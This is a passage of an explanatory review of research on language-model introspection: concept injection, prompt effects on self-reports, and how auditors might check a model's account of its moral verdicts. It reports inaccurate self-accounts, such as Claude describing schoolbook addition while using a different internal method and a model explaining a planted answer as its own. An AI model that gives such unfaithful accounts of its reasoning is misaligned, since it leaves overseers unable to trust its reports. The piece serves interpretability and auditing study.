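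Detecting that something is odd wouldn't by itself let a model identify which concept the researchers had added. But the injected pattern also makes the model more likely to output the matching word, so it could name the concept for that reason once it starts explaining what it detected. Singh and colleagues cite Lederman and Mahowald (2026), who found that models can detect an injection without being able to identify its content.

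The forum post *Introspection or entropy?* argues that open-weight models don't meet the conditions for distinguishing introspection from reports that merely vary with an internal state. One of its tests checks whether injection also makes models say yes to unrelated factual questions. Claude Opus 4.1 passed a similar check in Lindsey's experiments, so the models may really differ, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that.

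*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a harder task. The researchers alter a model's activations at one position in a text, or at none, and the model has to say which. To identify the position, the model must do more than report that something is odd. The researchers also found internal components that affect whether the model reports a change and which position it names. Singh and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence, although a component that locates a disturbance might still be a fairly simple detector.

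### How much depends on the prompt

A model may also contain information about an injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied noticing anything, but its activations contained clear signs of detection, which weakened in the last few layers. When the prompt accurately explained how a model might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives increased by only 0.6%.

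The explanation also helped the model identify which of nine concepts had been injected. The information its answers gave about the concept rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, whereas perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model was therefore detecting more than general noise, but its answers still left a lot of uncertainty about which concept it was.

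Training affects these reports too. Lindsey found that models without post-training did no better than chance overall, because they often reported injections that hadn't happened. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when a model was in its trained assistant role. They reported moderate detection rates with no false positives across a range of prompts, and concluded that post-training largely brings out the ability.

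Direct training can produce much better scores, but perhaps only on the trained task. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman taught a small model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and to name the concept with 84% accuracy. Training on detection alone did little to help it name concepts, and neither kind of training helped much when it had to control its own internal representations. A model trained to pass the injection test may therefore still be unable to report what affected its moral verdicts.

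In *LLM Introspection*, a review dated December 4, Shiller (2026) covered a year of this research and reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller also examined how models' trained habit of denying mental states affects their answers, and how much of the results can be explained without introspection. Shiller called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection. Shiller added that only the companies that made the most promising models can test them directly, and that researchers there should now show that their models are different.

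That seems a reasonable place to put the burden of proof. An explanation that works for Llama might not work for Claude, but a company that wants others to trust its model's self-reports is in the best position to check whether it does.

Reports can also change with the prompt, without anyone altering the activations. In Szeider's experiment, models rated their distress lower after using a tool that promised relief, and the tool's description alone was enough to produce the drop. When Szeider told the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress, the effect persisted in two of the four models. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect, so tool use alone doesn't explain the drop.

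*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), a workshop paper, tested the influence of examples. The researchers added an activation pattern for an emotion, such as joy, and recorded what the model then wrote. They asked the same model, without the pattern, what it would write if they pushed it toward joy. In some prompts they included examples of what it had written under a different emotion, such as anger. They scored each prediction by the words it shared with the two sets of answers:

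pull = overlap with the anger answer − overlap with the joy answer

A positive score means that the prediction was closer to the wrong emotion.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four wrong examples | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |

The wrong examples moved all three models in the wrong direction. But the scores without examples are very close to zero, while text written under the right emotion scores between −0.75 and −0.96. The models could hardly predict their altered behavior to begin with, so the examples had little self-knowledge to disrupt. The models also weren't in the state they were describing, so this tests prediction more than introspection.

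The paper's general argument is more convincing than its experiment. For any set of accurate reports, we can imagine a mechanism that produces the same reports from the prompt without using the model's internal state. Additional correct answers to the same prompts can't rule out such a mechanism. Researchers have to vary the state and the prompt separately to see which one changes the report.

### What should count as introspection?

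Some of this disagreement is about what "introspection" means. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that philosophers and psychologists don't agree about human introspection either. Some connect it closely with consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion.

In 2025, Comsa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" account of introspection for language models, under which a report can count as introspective without being immediate or relying on privileged access. In their main example, a model writes a short sentence about elephants, then judges from the sentence whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks words, is high or low. If the judgment is right, a causal chain connects the setting to the report through the text.

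The blogger Kind objects that replacing the text can break this chain. If a user sets a high temperature but presents a plain sentence about elephants as the model's own, the model will probably conclude that its temperature is low. Lindsey's definition excludes this kind of inference because the inference relies on the model's written output.

Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects the lightweight account altogether. She objects partly that introspection needs a subject who lasts through the process, whereas a company may process each step of a conversation separately, possibly in different data centers. She compares a model that describes its thoughts to a character in a novel, who may introspect within the story even though nobody is really introspecting.

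Her next objection is that a model can be wrong about whose state it is reporting. If you feel a pain, you can be wrong about its cause but not about whether it is yours. But a model that judges its temperature from a sentence could make the same judgment from another model's sentence, so it could be wrong about whose temperature it is judging. Claude Opus 4.5 made this kind of mistake when Wang and colleagues planted an answer and the model explained it as its own.

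Zakharova also argues that the lightweight account is too broad. The account draws on Kammerer and Frankish's definition, which requires only that a system represent its current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behavior. She replies that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so the definition has to explain what is special about introspection.

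These are serious objections to treating a model's reports as evidence of consciousness or a self, but they matter less for finding out where a verdict came from. An auditor needs to know whether information about the real cause reached the report, which could happen even in a system with no lasting self. The objection about planted text still matters to the auditor, because a report based on a transcript is only as reliable as the transcript.

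Singh and colleagues mention a different view, that people often learn what they believe by considering the subject itself. Someone asked whether they believe it will rain looks at the sky instead of examining their mind. A model asked whether it blames the woman who read the diary could likewise judge the case again and report the result. This is a good way to find out the verdict, but it doesn't show what caused it. Thinking again about the woman's worry and her flatmate's privacy wouldn't reveal that her telling the story had affected the verdict.

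### Checking a report from the inside

Researchers can sometimes see how a model reached an answer and compare that with the model's own explanation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

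The explanation describes a correct way to add, and most people who gave it would be telling the truth about how they add. Claude presumably learned the explanation from human writing, but it developed its own method through training to predict answers. A model could likewise learn its moral explanations from arguments in its training data rather than from how it reaches its verdicts.

Addition is easier to check because it has few steps and a definite answer. For less clear-cut questions, researchers have developed ways to translate activations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. They report that only a small part of what a model represents is available for it to report and reason with, while much more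 processing happens automatically. They also used the method to find reasoning that didn't appear in the model's output.

If this is right, a model could have access to some causes of its verdicts but not others. In the diary case, suppose the method found the idea "she needs reassurance" among the concepts the model was ready to mention, but the model cited only her good intentions. The model would have left out something it could have said, and training it to disclose more might help. But if her role as narrator had affected only the automatic processing, asking the model more carefully wouldn't help, and an auditor would have to test the effect from outside.

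Another tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses one network to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must contain information about them. The description may still include false details, and even if every concept in it is correct, it doesn't show which ones changed the answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that tools that describe activations in words didn't help Claude predict how edits to a prompt would change another model's behavior.

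Researchers need to change a model's activations as well as read them to check its explanation of a moral judgment. Suppose the model says it excused the woman because she was worried. If suppressing the activations that represent her worry doesn't make the model more likely to blame her, that explanation is probably wrong, however clearly her worry appeared in the activations. The suppression has to be precise, because a change that disrupts the whole judgment would also change the verdict.

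### When accuracy is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how a model arrives at an accurate report. The woman with the diary may only want to know whether her flatmate's sister would get the same answer. If the model's predictions of this kind have been right for many similar stories, she can reasonably rely on them, even if they come from common sense or from something the model learned about chatbots in general.

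The source of an accurate self-report matters much more when an auditor is looking for unusual values. Suppose 950 of 1,000 models judge wrongdoers more harshly for secrecy, while training has accidentally taught the other 50 to judge them more leniently for it. If every model relies on common sense and says that it disapproves of secrecy, 95% of the reports are true, but an auditor who relies on them will find none of the 50 unusual models.

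A self-description learned in training might identify some of those models, but Weckauff and colleagues found that equally harmful models can describe themselves in opposite ways, depending on which bad advice they learned from. Such a description could also become outdated when developers retrain the model. Access to the state that affects the verdict would be more useful, because the report would change whenever the state did. None of the injection experiments shows that models have this access for moral verdicts, because they test whether a model detects a concept, not whether it recognizes that the concept changed its judgment.

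Researchers could adapt concept injection to test this. While a model judges the woman with the diary, they could add a pattern for "loyalty" strong enough to reverse its usual verdict, then remove the pattern before asking for its reasons. If the pattern were still there, it might make the model talk about loyalty whether or not loyalty had affected the verdict. Researchers would also need to test moral concepts that leave the verdict unchanged and irrelevant concepts, such as "bread", that happen to change it. Otherwise the model could answer correctly by guessing that loyalty matters and bread doesn't.

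To test this, a second model should read the same transcripts and guess which concept changed each verdict. The comparison should use runs that ended in the same verdict, so that neither model could infer the concept from the verdict. If the model that made the judgments identified the real influences, including the odd ones, and the second model couldn't, the first model would have to be using information that wasn't in the text.
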